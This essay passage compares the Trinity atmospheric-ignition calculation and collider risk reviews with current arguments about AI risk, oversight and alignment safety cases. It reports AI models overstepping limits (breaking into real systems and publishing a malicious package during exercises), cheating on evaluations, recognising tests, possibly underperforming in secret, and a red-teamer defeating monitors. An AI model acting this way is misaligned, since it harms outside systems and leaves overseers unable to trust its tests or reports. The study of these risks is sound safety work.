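None of the physicists had said beforehand how small the risk needed to be. Kent tried to work it out from rules that already existed. British guidelines for burying nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk of a serious accident below one in a million, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Taking five deaths as typical, that is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. To be equally strict about an accident that kills six billion people, the risk has to be below

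5 × 10⁻⁶ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

This limit counts only people alive today. If humanity could otherwise last for another billion years at roughly its present numbers, about 10¹⁷ future lives are at stake, and the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. Compton's three in a million is three billion times the more lenient limit.

De Rújula thought it "absurd" to multiply a tiny probability by the world's population. Kent responded by asking whether the government would have allowed RHIC to run if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. It surely wouldn't have. A 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everybody has the same expected number of deaths, and anyone who dislikes gambling with large numbers of lives should find it at least as bad.

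Others proposed an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent objected that a company that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly defend itself by saying that far more die of natural causes. He took more seriously the complaint that he had left out the benefits of research. But the benefits would be a reason to accept the risk as worthwhile, and the laboratories had told people that it was negligible.

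Kent's limit faces a harder problem when it is put into the formula of Ord and colleagues. If a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, meeting the limit requires the chance of disaster in that case to be below one in a trillion. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that for an experiment in new physics, or could have established it for Trinity. Kent set out to judge only the limits drawn from nature, not the theoretical arguments, and his figure works well for that. Applied to the overall probability of disaster, including the chance that the argument is wrong, it would rule out nearly any experiment for which someone had proposed a somewhat plausible disaster. More practically, he suggested agreeing on acceptable limits in advance and having people with no stake in the experiment examine whether it meets them.

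### Investigation or reassurance?

In June 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, compared LA-602 with the Brookhaven review. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*, he considered LA-602 "a genuine discussion of the risks" and the Brookhaven review "a work of public relations". He did not think RHIC was dangerous, but it bothered him that everyone knew which answer the Brookhaven physicists were supposed to produce. In LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller worked through the physics for other scientists, marked their extrapolations, and ended by admitting that some other kind of burning might be possible. Busza and colleagues opened the Brookhaven review with a non-technical summary that declared every disaster "firmly excluded".

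Good evidence supports his suspicion about Brookhaven. On 19 July 1999, before the committee reported, Marburger announced that responsible scientists had found "no chance" of a disaster, according to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears*. Jaffe later said that no scientist who understood the physics had thought there was the slightest threat, and that the committee was an attempt to take the public's fears seriously.

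Yudkowsky was too kind to LA-602, though. Its abstract asserts a conclusion, although he wrote that the report doesn't begin with one. Its authors also knew what answer to expect, since several bombs had already gone off, and Teller wanted to build a much bigger one. The Brookhaven physicists did put awkward material in their appendices, including a case in which the Moon gave no useful limit.

Yudkowsky blamed the difference on the audience. A scientist who publicly admits any uncertainty about destroying the world may lose the funding for a whole field, so he suggested that an honest assessment has to be written for scientists and kept secret from the public for fifty years. His readers objected that Teller's group may have been frank because the military would pay for the bomb regardless, in which case secrecy had little to do with it. They also argued that secrecy leaves the main conflict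 of interest in place, because the people assessing the risk may still want the experiment to go ahead, and that the public can't decide which risks are worth taking if it never hears about them. Yudkowsky agreed that he had no solution to this last problem and claimed only that a secret analysis was better than none.

The history of the Brookhaven review is an argument against secrecy. Kent, who worked on neither review, could correct the "comfortable margin of error" because Busza and colleagues had published their numbers. No outsider could do the same for LA-602 during the 33 years it stayed secret. By October 2002, Los Alamos had removed it from public access on government instructions. Kent attributed the removal to security worries after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

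## Who invokes Trinity in the debate about AI, and what do they conclude?

People on opposite sides of the debate about AI cite atmospheric ignition. Max Tegmark wants AI companies to follow the physicists' example. An OpenAI researcher has cited the same physicists as people who gambled with the world to win a race, and Jason Matheny thinks they did the calculation too late. Sceptics about AI risk can point to ignition as a fear that went away once somebody analysed it. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* uses Fermi's bets only as an opening anecdote, though it adds that Bethe had already found ignition almost certainly impossible.

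### A number for losing control

In May 2025 Tegmark called on companies trying to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at everything, to calculate the probability that they will lose control of it. He calls this probability the Compton constant. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He estimated a 90 per cent probability that highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

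The idea comes from a paper Tegmark wrote with three of his students. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) points out that other dangerous industries work to numerical limits. American regulators want fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours from civilian aircraft, and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that a reactor's core will be damaged. AI has no such limit, and experts disagree widely about the risk. Yann LeCun considers it negligible, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei puts it at 10 to 20 per cent, and Geoffrey Hinton thinks loss of control is the default outcome. A shared method of calculation would at least show which assumptions they disagree about.

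The history supports Tegmark's proposal less well than the comparison with aircraft and reactors does. Engels and colleagues give Compton's figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times what Pearl Buck reported, while The Guardian gives it as one in three million, about a ninth of what she reported. Engels and colleagues call the story "apocryphal" but still say Compton supported the Trinity test because of his estimate. As far as anyone knows, nobody on the Manhattan Project calculated a probability of ignition.

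### Guards and Houdinis

To estimate the risk of losing control, Engels and colleagues studied scalable oversight, the proposal that weaker AI systems should supervise stronger ones. They treated it as a contest between a "Guard", which supervises, and a "Houdini", which tries to get round the Guard. Fifteen language models played both roles in four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which of the other players is secretly killing them.
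- In Debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question and a third judges which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard looks for it.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to win people's trust and escape, while a monitor tries to stop it. Another language model decides what happens each month.

They gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, on the Elo scale that chess players use. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

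P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard an even chance, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, rise in a straight line as it gets more capable, and level off when it can't play any better. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game they used as a check.

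The last step is to extend the lines to systems stronger than any they tested. A Guard far behind a Houdini will usually lose, so the plan is to go up in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Every stage has to succeed. If skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, the chance of getting through n stages is

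P = [1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400)]⁻ⁿ,

where g is the final system's lead over the first Guard in general ability, and d is its lead in the game itself. Adding stages makes each one easier but creates another chance to fail. The table shows what the formula gives when g is 400 points.

| Final Houdini's lead in the game (d) | Best number of stages | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 1 | 9% |
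| None | 2 | 58% |
| 400 points behind | 2 | 94% |

The same gap in general ability can therefore mean near-certain success or near-certain failure, depending on how far the task favours the Guard. Using the lines they had fitted to their four games, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success at a 400-point gap as 51.7 per cent for Debate and only 9.4 per cent for Wargames. (The Debate figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.)

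The newspaper's 90 per cent figure doesn't appear in the paper. It probably comes from Wargames and Backdoor Code, where oversight fails about nine times in ten at that gap.

### Why 90 per cent is not a physical bound

That figure depends on several assumptions. The researchers told the Houdini to try to escape, so 90 per cent is the chance that a system escapes *if it tries*. If only one such system in ten would try, the overall risk would be 9 per cent. The researchers also chose the 400-point gap. The models listed in the blog version of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* span only 274 points, so the estimate extends the fitted lines well beyond the data. It assumes that those lines stay straight and that success at one stage doesn't affect the next.

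For every doubtful number in LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose a value that made the danger look greater, whereas the errors in the oversight estimate could go either way. The estimate assumes that every system tries to escape, which exaggerates the danger. It also relies on ordinary models told to act deceptively, which may understate the danger, because a model trained to deceive would probably be better at it. The 90 per cent is therefore a rough central estimate for some simple games, not an upper or lower limit on the real risk.

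"Constant" is a misleading word too. Nobody can redesign nitrogen, but developers can redesign oversight, and the blog version recommends choosing tasks in which Guards start ahead and improve faster than Houdinis. The risk also comes round again with each new system. If every round of oversight has a probability p of failing permanently, the number of rounds before the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

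ln(½) / ln(1 − p).

If each round carries an independent 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the cumulative chance reaches 50 per cent after between six and seven rounds. At three in a million per round, it takes about 231,000. Atomic tests didn't accumulate risk like this, because the air was the same every time.

Tegmark could fairly reply that he doesn't need a precise number, because getting from 90 per cent down to Compton's threshold would take a combined error of a factor of 300,000, and the companies should have to show where that error is. But by one account Teller's first rough equations were alarming too, until better numbers removed the problem. An alarming rough calculation is a very good reason to do a better one before going ahead, but it doesn't yet establish that the danger is real.

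### Testing anyway

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, in case that becomes necessary. They say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Stan (2026) covered it on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and it later reached 1,171 signatures.

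Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that American laboratories could probably coordinate, and that an arms race with China was the larger threat. Zhao cited the Manhattan Project as a precedent, saying that people on the project thought they might "ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and tested the bomb anyway. Zhao argued that countries in a race over AI might accept similarly excessive risks, with outcomes as bad as the general disempowerment of humanity.

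Someone replying online in August objected that this gets the history wrong. The physicists had refuted Teller's idea before the test, so they did not set off the bomb wondering whether everyone would die. The writer regarded as at best a dramatisation the scene in Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* where Oppenheimer tells Groves that the chances are "near zero". The writer did not use this to dismiss the dangers of AI, but praised the physicists for exaggerating the danger wherever they were unsure and recommended doing the same now.

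The reply is closer to the truth than Zhao's comment. The feared fuel was nitrogen, not oxygen. But the reply takes most of its physics from LA-602, which nobody had yet written in July 1945. It also puts the probability of disaster at zero, which is a claim about how nitrogen behaves rather than about how sure the physicists could be.

Zhao's warning only partly fits the history. Fear of Germany did drive the work in 1942, but there was no bomb to explode then, and Germany had surrendered by the time there was one. The project continued at full speed without the rival that had justified it, which suggests a rather different warning. An agreement between the United States and China would remove one reason for haste in AI, but momentum, deadlines and the wish to see the technology work could all remain.

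In another respect, Zhao's point is stronger for AI than for Trinity. Haste could have led the physicists to check their argument less carefully, but it couldn't have made nitrogen burn more easily. An AI company in a hurry may both build a more dangerous system and check it less carefully.

Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, makes the argument about races without the ignition story. He searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for physicists' reasons for building a weapon they knew could wipe out humanity, and found them "eerily similar" to those of AI developers. He thinks it extremely likely that someone will build superintelligence if it is feasible. This is a sounder use of the Manhattan Project, because the danger of nuclear war was real and nobody had refuted it.

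### Assessing the danger first

In the statement that CSET reproduces, Matheny concluded from Trinity that we need "careful risk assessments beforehand rather than after the fact". His examples were using AI in missile warning and using gene editing on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Missile warning is a good example because a false alarm could start a nuclear war, and nobody can run a full trial of that.

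Matheny's history is mistaken, since the first calculations came well before Trinity, but nearly everything an outsider could use to check them came afterwards. His advice still makes sense if it is changed slightly to say that an assessment should exist, in a form others can examine, before the act it assesses.

AI Impacts tried to learn from a wider set of cases. Besides Trinity, the colliders and AI itself, its survey covers two episodes in which scientists could not calculate the danger with any confidence:

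- In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from a gut bacterium. He planned to put the result into live bacteria, but other biologists persuaded him to stop in case they escaped. In 1974 a committee that he chaired asked for a moratorium on some experiments of this kind, and biologists observed it even though many disagreed. A conference at Asilomar in California the next year let most of the work resume under strict rules and ruled out the most dangerous experiments.
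- From about 2005, astronomers argued over whether to send messages to extraterrestrials who might turn out to be hostile. A committee drafted a principle in 2007 that a body representing humanity should decide. Nobody adopted it, and the argument went on.

Asilomar is probably a better precedent for AI than Trinity is. Berg later said that the biologists had overestimated the risks, but that without data, it was "sensible to choose the prudent approach." They could correct that mistake by relaxing the rules as experiments turned out to be safe. In 1945 there was no small, safe version of the test to learn from.

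AI Impacts concludes that scientists usually want the acceptable risk of extinction to be extremely small, but the evidence for this is thin. Compton's limit is reported second-hand, and the collider physicists called their results safe without first setting a limit. The only limit quoted for AI is not extremely small. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his "might be as high as" 2 per cent if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions, which is more than 6,000 times Compton's limit and means about 160 million expected deaths.

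Even Aaronson's limit of 2 per cent is below the 5 to 10 per cent chance that the median AI researcher gave an outcome as bad as human extinction, in a survey that AI Impacts cites. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That is over 33,000 times Compton's threshold. Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control.

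Hubinger's number, like Compton's, is a credence, and no published calculation supports it. It also covers the whole industry, whereas a limit on acceptable risk applies to a decision that somebody can take. A company might argue that stopping alone would barely reduce the total risk, just as abandoning the American bomb in 1942 would not have protected the atmosphere from a German one. That argument supports the sort of coordination that *Pacing the Frontier* requests, but it doesn't make a 10 per cent risk acceptable.

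### A fear that went away

The clearest sceptical use of Trinity is in an older talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (Idle Words, 2016). He opens with atmospheric ignition, which he calls a legitimate concern, and says the physicists could trust their analysis because the laws of nuclear reactions were "straightforward and fairly well understood." He then turns to the fear of a different runaway reaction, in which an AI keeps redesigning itself until it is far more intelligent than we are. He sets out the premises behind that fear one at a time, from the existence of thinking minds to the claim that an AI would want to improve itself.

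A sceptic can make a good argument from the episode that alarm among clever people is weak evidence of danger, even when it lasts. Teller was brilliant and had exactly the right expertise, yet Bethe soon found the flaws in his idea, and the fear persisted for decades after the question was answered.

The comparison fits AI less well when it comes to who was worried. The people who studied ignition most closely, including Teller, were the most reassured, and the doubts persisted among people further away, such as Compton and Bridgman. With AI, some of the people closest to the problem are among the most alarmed, and The Economist reports that professional forecasters were more optimistic than AI experts. There are other explanations for this pattern. People who already fear AI may be more likely to choose a career in AI safety, and LeCun is an expert who isn't alarmed. There may also be a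 commercial motive. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball, who also wrote the Nautilus account of the ignition scare, calls AI doom a story imposed by the industry itself. Axios found that many people took Hubinger's statement as either a blunder or fear marketing. Still, Bethe answered the worry about ignition well enough to satisfy the person who raised it, and nobody has yet done that for AI.

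Some recent sceptics argue on other grounds. The computer scientist Cal Newport was alarmed by how casually Hubinger's colleagues talked about billions of deaths, but he replied the next day that no one knows how to build superintelligence or even whether it is possible. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) argues that many key innovations are missing and that AI companies avoid this problem by assuming their models will invent better models. If he is right, AI has no equivalent of the Trinity bomb to worry about yet.

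The hydrogen bomb is an awkward precedent for Newport, because Teller and Ulam found a working design only a year after most people at Los Alamos had concluded that the old one would fail. AI research is also moving quickly. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI noted in his comment on the July petition that it took only four years to go from the first widely used chatbots to superhuman software engineering and breakthroughs in mathematics. Newport may still be right about superintelligence, but the fact that nobody knows how to build it offers limited reassurance, because that could change with little warning.

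*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats fear of AI as the latest in a line of panics that all proved wrong, including predictions of mass famine in the 1960s. The fear of atmospheric ignition would fit on its list. A record of failed predictions is a reason to start out doubtful, but any such list includes only predicted disasters that people survived, and it doesn't separate baseless fears from dangers that somebody averted. One of the paper's examples is also weak, because it contrasts a prediction that a pandemic would kill tens of millions with 7 million deaths from Covid-19, roughly the number officially reported. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in the first two years alone.

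In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) objects more broadly that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Part of the problem with the ignition analogy is that people compare AI with different versions of the story.

### The year each version describes

Zhao describes physicists who feared they might burn the air, which fits a short period in the summer of 1942, after Teller raised the question and before Bethe answered it. The August reply describes July 1945 fairly well, at least for the theorists who had done the work, but its evidence dates from 1946. The sceptics say analysis has fully disposed of the fear, which fits the years after 1979, when Weaver and Wood published their analysis. Tegmark says somebody calculated the odds and approved the test because they were low enough, which does not match what happened in any year.

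Finding the missing report that Konopinski and Teller wrote in 1943 would do the most to settle the remaining disagreements. If it proved to be a careful argument with pessimistic numbers, as its reported safety margin of 60 suggests, Matheny's complaint would be only about secrecy and Zhao's example would be hard to defend. If it turned out to be a few pages of rough estimates, Matheny and Zhao would both have a stronger case than the surviving documents give them.

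## Could an argument that an AI system is aligned match the Trinity calculation?

The people who could follow the ignition argument had good reasons to accept it. They knew which disaster they were ruling out. Their theory of nuclear collisions already explained how the stars burn. Where they lacked a measurement, they could use the largest possible value, and dividing the energy lost by the energy gained gave them the safety margin. Nitrogen also behaves the same way whether or not anyone studies it. An argument that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend even when nobody is watching, would need a counterpart to each of these reasons.

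### How a safety case works

Many researchers want AI companies to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe for a particular use. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, following a 1988 fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model, used by the company's own engineers, will not cause a catastrophe". The argument divides that claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, and supports each with evidence such as test results. A reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the weakest step.

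LA-602 fits this pattern fairly well. Its main claim is that no bomb then under consideration could ignite the air. The smaller claims concern the energy balance and the size of the bomb. The gap is also easy to find, because the argument about a spreading wave covers only a flat wave.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments about AI into types. Three of them apply to current systems:

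- The system is unable to cause the harm. Developers give it good tools, coaching and many attempts, and it still fails at some step that the harm would require.
- The system could cause the harm, but its surroundings would stop it. It has limited access, for example, and other software and people monitor what it does.
- The system could cause the harm and nothing would stop it, but its developers have grounds to trust it not to try.

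(The fourth type, for very advanced systems, relies on the advice of other AI systems, which moves the question of trust to the advisers.)

An argument that an AI system is safe is an argument that it is aligned only if it argues for trusting the system. A model that would sabotage its developers if it could can still be safe because it is too weak to do so or because good enough barriers contain it. Careful arguments for containment even assume that the model is hostile. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) have a team of people try their best to make an AI agent leak confidential data, then use the team's success rate to estimate how much damage a hostile agent could do.

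The Trinity argument was that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. The closest AI safety argument is that a system is unable to cause the feared harm. That argument doesn't show whether the system would choose to cause harm if it could, so it isn't evidence of alignment, and it goes out of date as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) work at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. They add, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities they track are getting harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, and the estimate of its ability depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

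Containment also has to keep up with what models can do. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, playing the part of a misbehaving AI (METR, 2026). The researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost at once if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, but someone will have to repeat the exercise for later models.

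Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 uses numbered claims, much like a safety case. It starts with what to expect from the model, given earlier models and the incentives in training. It then claims that Anthropic's tests found no dangerous, coherent goals of the model's own, and that the model could not have undermined those tests, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks.

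The case for trusting the model therefore depends on its being unable to undermine its tests, since a model that could do so could pass them whatever its aims were. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February used the same structure, but this kind of argument will become harder to defend as models get more reliable. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April on the newer Claude Mythos Preview, examined how well the model could keep secrets and reason without showing its reasoning. A model would need both abilities to hide its aims.

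Work on full alignment safety cases is still at an early stage. At the end of 2025, METR (2025) listed such work among the things it hoped to begin in 2026.

### Defining the harm

Atmospheric ignition has a physical definition, so nobody would have had to debate whether it had happened. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses a much vaguer risk, that of misaligned actions "that substantially contribute to later catastrophic outcomes", and finds it very low but not fully negligible. Somebody has to decide what counts as a substantial contribution, and years could pass between the action and the catastrophe. If a model slightly distorted its developers' safety research, for example, the damage might not appear until a later model went wrong.

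A narrower claim is easier to test. Korbak and colleagues ask only whether an agent working inside a company could leak data. But narrow safety cases cover only the harms somebody has thought to list. Percy Bridgman raised this problem in 1946, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller faced it when they could not rule out a "less simple mode of burning". Even a large number of narrow cases would not establish what the system is trying to do.

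### A theory to extrapolate with

Gamow's formula let physicists predict how rarely nitrogen would react at temperatures they had never tried. A comparable theory of AI would let developers predict, from how they trained a model, what it would do in situations they had never tested. AI Impacts notes that the understanding of intelligence lacks the strong foundation that nuclear physics has, and that nobody has dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans.

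AI developers have many more measurements than the wartime physicists had, but much less theory. In September 2026 Anthropic tried to find out why Claude Mythos 5 had reasoned badly about evidence in a serious incident. Anthropic could search the training data and run the model as often as it liked, but it still couldn't identify a single root cause.

One attempt to supply some theory comes from Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developers train the agent through debate, a contest in which another capable AI system points out flaws in its answers, in the hope that honesty will be the winning strategy. The safety case holds only if four things are true:

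1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent stays honest while the company uses it.
4. The company's work can tolerate some errors.

The second condition connects what the developers can measure with what they want to know, as Gamow's formula did at Los Alamos. Nobody has yet shown that this condition holds for real systems. The fourth condition excludes any use in which a single mistake would be fatal, so even a completed case of this kind could not have justified a test like Trinity.

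*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach closer to a mathematical proof. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For a system running a nuclear power station, the proof might show that no command the system can issue will overheat the reactor. Such a proof would cover every situation in the world model, including those nobody had tried. LA-602's claim about air "at any temperature" would likewise cover temperatures nobody had tested.

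Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, and somebody still has to show that the symbols match the world. He thinks this is hopeless for many of the worst dangers. Proving that a system will never help create a deadly virus, for example, would require a detailed model of human biology, which nobody has. Supporters can reply that a world model may include its own uncertainty, and that a proof for a narrow task is still worth having. Both replies seem right, but they support provably safe power stations much better than a provably aligned general assistant.

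Producing the proofs may turn out to be the easiest part. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. But checking a proof doesn't show that the world model it relies on is correct. A flawless proof based on the assumptions behind Castle Bravo would still have predicted 6 megatons instead of the actual 15.

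### Assuming the worst

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could safely overestimate the nitrogen cross section because the size of the nuclei set an upper limit on it. For AI, the equivalent quantity is how often a model would do something seriously harmful in the situations it will meet. Researchers can argue for containment by assuming the worst possible value, that the model always tries to do harm, and checking whether the barriers hold. They can't argue for alignment this way, because a model that always tries to do harm is not aligned. They have to estimate the rate, and the estimate depends greatly on which situations they count.

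Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described each exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases and built a simulated exercise with the same kind of misconfiguration. The table compares the results.

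| Situations counted | Serious incidents or harmful actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's widest search, about 481 million | 7 runs | 1 in 69 million |
| Evaluation runs with possible internet access, as counted in July, 141,006 | 6 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Simulated exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | — | About 30% |
| Simulated exercise, Claude Mythos 5 | — | About 80% |

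A safety case that gave only the rate of 1 in 69 million would be very misleading, because nearly all those transcripts came from situations with little opportunity to do this kind of harm. Following LA-602's policy would mean using the 80 per cent figure. Even that may be too low, because it comes from the worst situation found so far, and there may be worse ones.

The exercises also relied on the computers being cut off from the internet, which nobody had adequately checked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar failure. Anthropic had filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, but from May 2025 until April 2026 they were not running on its contractors' conversations. The physicists didn't have to check for this kind of failure, because nobody can switch off the Coulomb barrier. A safety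 case for AI needs evidence that each safeguard is running, as well as evidence that it is effective when it runs.

### How visible is the margin?

Anthropic disclosed the missing filters itself, in the Risk Report it published on 14 August 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because the company was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. This openness is closer to the frankness of LA-602 than to the reassuring summary that opened the Brookhaven review.

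For misalignment, however, the report gives nothing comparable to LA-602's safety factor. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a guide to the 186-page report on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". These ratings show the direction of change, but not how wrong the evidence would have to be for the risk to become unacceptable. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models passed them too consistently for the tests to measure further improvement.

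For automated research, there was at least a number to compare with a limit. Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects its models to improve at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The public August report said that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

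That leaves a margin of about 1.5 per cent. LA-602 also found a small safety factor, 1.6, but it used assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The 1.97 comes from an ordinary estimate, which could easily be wrong by more than 1.5 per cent.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But it said those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold, and the public wording had understated the acceleration. "Roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". Crossing an early-warning threshold doesn't mean that a catastrophe is close, but the warning is of little use if the company understates the figure behind it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold because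 of what it expected from future models.

### Who checks the argument?

METR's reviews give AI safety arguments the outside check that the Trinity calculation seems to have lacked. Bowman and colleagues published their 2025 report with an internal review and one by METR. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February report. Both times it published its original review and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's changes, so readers could compare them.

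The reviewers differ widely in how much they can see and say. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the August report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages but did neither. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

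METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

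Outsiders have to take METR's judgement on trust, much as most people at Los Alamos took Bethe's. METR doesn't build the models, which makes it a better judge in one respect. But outsiders can't correct redacted numbers as Adrian Kent corrected the Brookhaven review. If secrecy is unavoidable, a second organisation with the same access could disagree with METR on the basis of the same information.

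Preparing for an outside review can also turn up evidence. In July Anthropic reported three of the break-ins after going through 141,006 evaluation runs. The office of U.S. Representative Casar asked whether the company could now affirm that these were the only ones. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found the fourth, which it had not caught earlier because its first search missed some of the runs.

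### A subject that can recognise a test

Many recent AI models can tell that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed about equally well on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that an unchanged score means OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models advance. The two models could also be about equally well aligned, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

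Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deception, had already raised this problem about GPT-6 Astra. Transformer quotes Apollo's judgement that, given the model's awareness, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way. OpenAI wrote that if the model secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

A little arithmetic shows why more testing may not help. Let m be the credence that a model is misaligned before any tests. Let r be the chance that a misaligned model would recognise this kind of test and behave well in it, and let d be the chance that a single test exposes a misaligned model that doesn't recognise it. If an aligned model always passes, the credence that the model is misaligned after n passes is

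P = mB / (mB + 1 − m), where B = r + (1 − r)(1 − d)ⁿ.

B is the chance that a misaligned model passes every test. It never falls below r, however many tests the developers run. The table assumes that m is 10 per cent and d is 50 per cent.

| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the tests (r) | After 1 pass | After 10 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 0.01% | Practically zero |
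| 10% | 5.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

If there is any substantial chance that the model recognises the tests, the last 90 add almost nothing. Several safety arguments that share an assumption have the same problem. Using different kinds of tests helps more than repeating one kind, as long as a model that recognises one kind would not recognise them all.

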